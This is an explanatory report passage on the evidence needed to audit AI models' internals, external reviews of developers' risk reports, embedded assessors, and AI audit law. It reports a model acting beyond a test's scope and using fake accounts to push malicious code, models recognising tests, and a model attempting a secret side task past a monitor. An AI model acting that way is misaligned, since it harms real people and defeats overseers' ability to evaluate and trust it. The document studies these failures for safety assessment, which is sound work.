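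Reading the model's written reasoning is not enough to rule out test awareness. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic found clear signs of such awareness in about 5 per cent of automated test conversations with Opus 4. But Anthropic acknowledges in a post on its Alignment Science Blog that choosing transcripts in which a model does not mention a test is far from enough to rule out subtler awareness.

A 2026 incident shows why the distinction matters. The UK's AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills on a simulated network, with internet access on and some of Anthropic's safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*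 (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

Newer models behaved better when researchers tested them, but Anthropic and the institute disagreed about why. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have recognised that they were being tested. More tests of the same sort cannot distinguish between these explanations. Suppressing the newer models' representation of being tested could help, provided the researchers had first shown that this edit works on those models.

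The warehouse engineers could use the same design. If their robot's network forms one pattern of activations in the test hall and another in customers' buildings, they can insert the second pattern during a stopping test. If the robot still brakes, and a separate check shows that the edit took effect, this weakens the defeater that the robot's good record depends on recognising the test hall.

### An outside verdict on the August report

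Anthropic's next full *Risk Report* (August 2026) covered Claude Mythos 5. The company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. The report again combines several arguments. Anthropic considers severe, pervasive misalignment "unlikely" based on its alignment assessment, and "very unlikely" only when it adds its experience with earlier models, its deliberate attempts to produce misaligned models, and its knowledge of the training process. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

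METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

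This is the most informative verdict so far on the value of internal evidence. An experienced reviewer accepted the top claim but gave little weight to the argument that dangerous goals were absent, which is the part that audits of internals are supposed to strengthen. The evidence on capabilities came largely from behaviour. For example, Opus 4.6 succeeded in only 18 per cent of attempts when Anthropic told it to carry out a secret side task while a monitor read its reasoning. Such evidence loses its value as models improve, so safety cases will have to rely more on the claim that dangerous goals are absent just when models have become better at defeating that claim.

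Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether the reasoning followed from the evidence but could not rerun experiments on the activations. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither.

### What the reviewers of DeepMind's case found missing

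Similarly, the six people who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro examined the argument rather than the model. DeepMind had based the case on behavioural tests of the model's abilities. As the reviewers explain in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, they first read the case independently and noted their concerns. They then checked its scope and logic, searched for counterclaims, and assessed how strongly the test results supported the claims about stealth and situational awareness. The review took about four person-months.

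Most of the gaps they found were in the support for the steps between evidence and claim, including the premise about stealth and the threshold for situational awareness. Activations could not have filled those gaps. Even a perfect measurement of how well Gemini represents its own situation would not show the level at which situational awareness becomes dangerous.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) then used the DeepMind case in an exercise about a fictional company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI coding agent to write their software. The company would benefit from a safety case for the agent that it could include in its own safety case, but Barrett and colleagues report that frontier developers do not currently offer these to customers. The warehouse company has the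 same problem with its maintenance assistant. If it buys the assistant from a developer and can only send it prompts, it cannot check claims about the assistant's internals.

### The access an outsider needs

Different findings require different kinds of access:

| To check | An outsider needs |
|---|---|
| A probe's score | Activations for inputs that the outsider chose and labelled |
| The effect of editing a representation | The ability to change activations while the model runs |
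| Whether safety training created a representation | An earlier version of the model |
| Where a behaviour came from | The training data, or a way to search it |
| Whether the result applies to the product | Proof that the tested weights are the ones in use |

An outsider can check a model without a copy of the weights if the developer runs the outsider's code and returns the results, although the outsider then has to trust that the developer ran it on the right model. Who chooses the inputs also matters, because if the developer supplies both the probe and the test set, the check will reproduce any shortcut the two share.

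Seth and Sankarapu compare the access that governance rules implicitly require with the access that outside evaluators routinely have. Their scale has five levels, from lowest to highest: sending prompts, reading documents, partial access to internals, full access to the weights, and a state inspector inside the company. If the evidence for a rule requires a higher level than evaluators routinely have, nobody outside the company can properly check the claims. Seth and Sankarapu call the difference between the two levels an audit gap.

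They examined seven laws and sets of guidelines closely and found none in which *V* reached *A* for every claim. They think secure arrangements for sharing access could close the gap for Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. They rate California's SB 53 worse because they think its claims about catastrophic risk presume access that evaluators do not have at scale. They consider behavioural tests sufficient for claims about bias or about whether a model has a particular ability.

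These ratings involve a good deal of judgement, and Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that they are partly normative. A law that asks a company to assess its own risks does not necessarily imply that an outsider must be able to inspect the model's activations. Seth and Sankarapu checked only 4 of the 21 instruments in their full list against the original legal text. They also based *V* on voluntary agreements from 2024 and 2025, and some evaluators now have much better access.

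### Assessors inside the companies

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Akinai (2026) reported for the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun that the METR staff can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and have company hardware and desks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

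OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Goodfire's inclusion is promising for evidence from model internals because the company builds interpretability tools, including the sparse autoencoders that Sheshadri and colleagues used in AuditBench.

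These arrangements could close much of the audit gap at two companies. An embedded assessor could choose new scenes or prompts, rerun an edit with random controls, and see which experiments the developer ran but did not report. Whether assessors will do this depends on the agreed scope and the time available. None of the published METR reviews discussed here describes an outside team repeating a developer's experiment on activations.

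While reviewing the 2025 pilot, METR asked questions that exposed a miscommunication within Anthropic about how Opus 4 was trained. Some of that training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning, which made the reasoning less reliable as evidence. An auditor who tested only the finished model might never have found this out. Anthropic says the exchange helped speed up changes to its practices.

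In May 2026, METR also published its view that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the report's conclusion about the risk from AI systems automating research (METR, 2026). Being able to publish such a finding matters as much as being able to make it, because even an assessor with full access adds little to the developer's own word if it may publish only favourable results.

Redactions make an audit harder to check. METR's evaluators had extensive access to private data for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and describe in general terms what was missing. But much of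 the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation.

The same could happen to a finding about internals, because details of a model's features or layers may be commercially sensitive. A useful published report would then include at least the claim, the number of tests, the controls, the result and the assessor's verdict, so that readers could judge whether the experiment was the right test of the claim even if they could not repeat it.

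### After the next update

A finding about activations is established only for the weights that were tested. Further training can move a representation to a different direction, weaken its effect on the output, or leave it unchanged while something else starts to override it. Step 6 of the warehouse argument therefore counts as failed when the company installs new software, until somebody checks that the finding still holds.

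Frequent model releases make checking these audits demanding. Anthropic published a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its *Alignment Risk Update* on Claude Mythos Preview in April, and a report covering Mythos 5 in August. The 2025 pilot covered Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 but excluded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which were already available when Anthropic finalised the report.

Developers can sometimes use an older model's record as evidence about a similar new one. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 was so similar to Opus 4.5 in training and ability that the older model's good record counted in the newer one's favour. The company warned that developers can't use this argument to show that all future models will be safe. Small risks also accumulate over successive updates. If each update had an independent 5 per cent chance of invalidating a finding, the finding would have only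 about a 60 per cent chance of still holding after ten unchecked updates.

Repeating an experiment takes much less work than designing it, because the engineers already have the scenes, labels, controls and pass marks. After each update to the robot, they could first run the old probe for "person in the path" unchanged. If it fails but a newly trained probe succeeds, the network still represents people, but in a different direction. In that case they should repeat the edits, because the old results do not show that the new representation affects the motors. They should repeat the ordinary stopping tests after every update, whatever the probe's result.

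This is more urgent when a guard reads the network's activations. If an update shifts the representation and nobody adjusts the guard, the guard may fail to apply the brakes when a person is in the way. The company could prevent this by allowing the robot to start only if the installed weights match the guard's record of the approved ones. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes, is enough for that comparison.

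Seth and Sankarapu suggest something similar for frontier models, where by 2028 a developer could submit a machine-readable certificate from a 72-hour audit in protected hardware. The certificate would include a probe's AUROC, the size of an intervention's effect, and a hash. Such a certificate would need an expiry condition as well as a date, since one day of further training could make it obsolete.

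### What the law asks for

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from theft and attack, and evaluate them, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour. Companies can sign the accompanying code of practice to help show that they comply. The code calls for state-of-the-art evaluations and, in many cases, independent external evaluators. It provides for evaluators to have access to activations where appropriate, but companies can comply without any finding about activations.

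California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. Seth and Sankarapu note that an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would also have required outside safety assessments, but the governor vetoed it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, 2026).

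The law firm Morrison Foerster describes Illinois's law as the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor could ask how a company supports a claim about a model's hidden goals, and might find evidence from the model's internals useful in judging the answer.

None of these laws requires evidence from a model's internals. That seems right for now, because a legal duty to submit probe scores would encourage companies to produce them whether or not they supported a safety claim. A more useful rule would require developers that rely on internal evidence to let an independent assessor reproduce it on the current model.

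### What an audit could claim now

The table assumes an auditor who can read and edit activations, choose the test inputs, and publish the result.

| Claim | Could an audit support it now? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| This version of the model represents a stated fact in the tested conditions | Yes | Probes with proper baselines can establish this, and an outsider can repeat them |
| Changing that representation changes a stated output in the tested conditions | Yes, if the edits pass their controls | Researchers have done this for a board game and a small physics simulation |
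| The model has a particular hidden behaviour | Yes, once the auditor finds it and confirms it in the model's behaviour | Internal tools led investigators to some planted behaviours in AuditBench, though prompts often worked better |
| The model's good test results do not depend on its recognising tests | Partly | Anthropic can suppress representations of being tested, but the model may recognise tests in other ways |
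| The model has no hidden objective of the kinds that auditors have planted in similar models | Partly | The exercises so far are few, and most used weaker models |
| The model has no misaligned goal that is active in many contexts | Partly, alongside other evidence | Anthropic thinks its investigation would probably have found one, but METR was not confident in the company's methods |
| A finding still holds after an update | Only if the auditor repeats the tests | Further training can change both the representation and its effects |
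| The model never misbehaves in rare, untested situations | No | Anthropic does not expect its own investigations to find such behaviour |
| The robot will stop for every person in its operational domain | No, not from internal evidence alone | The claim also depends on untested scenes, braking distance and the rest of the machine |
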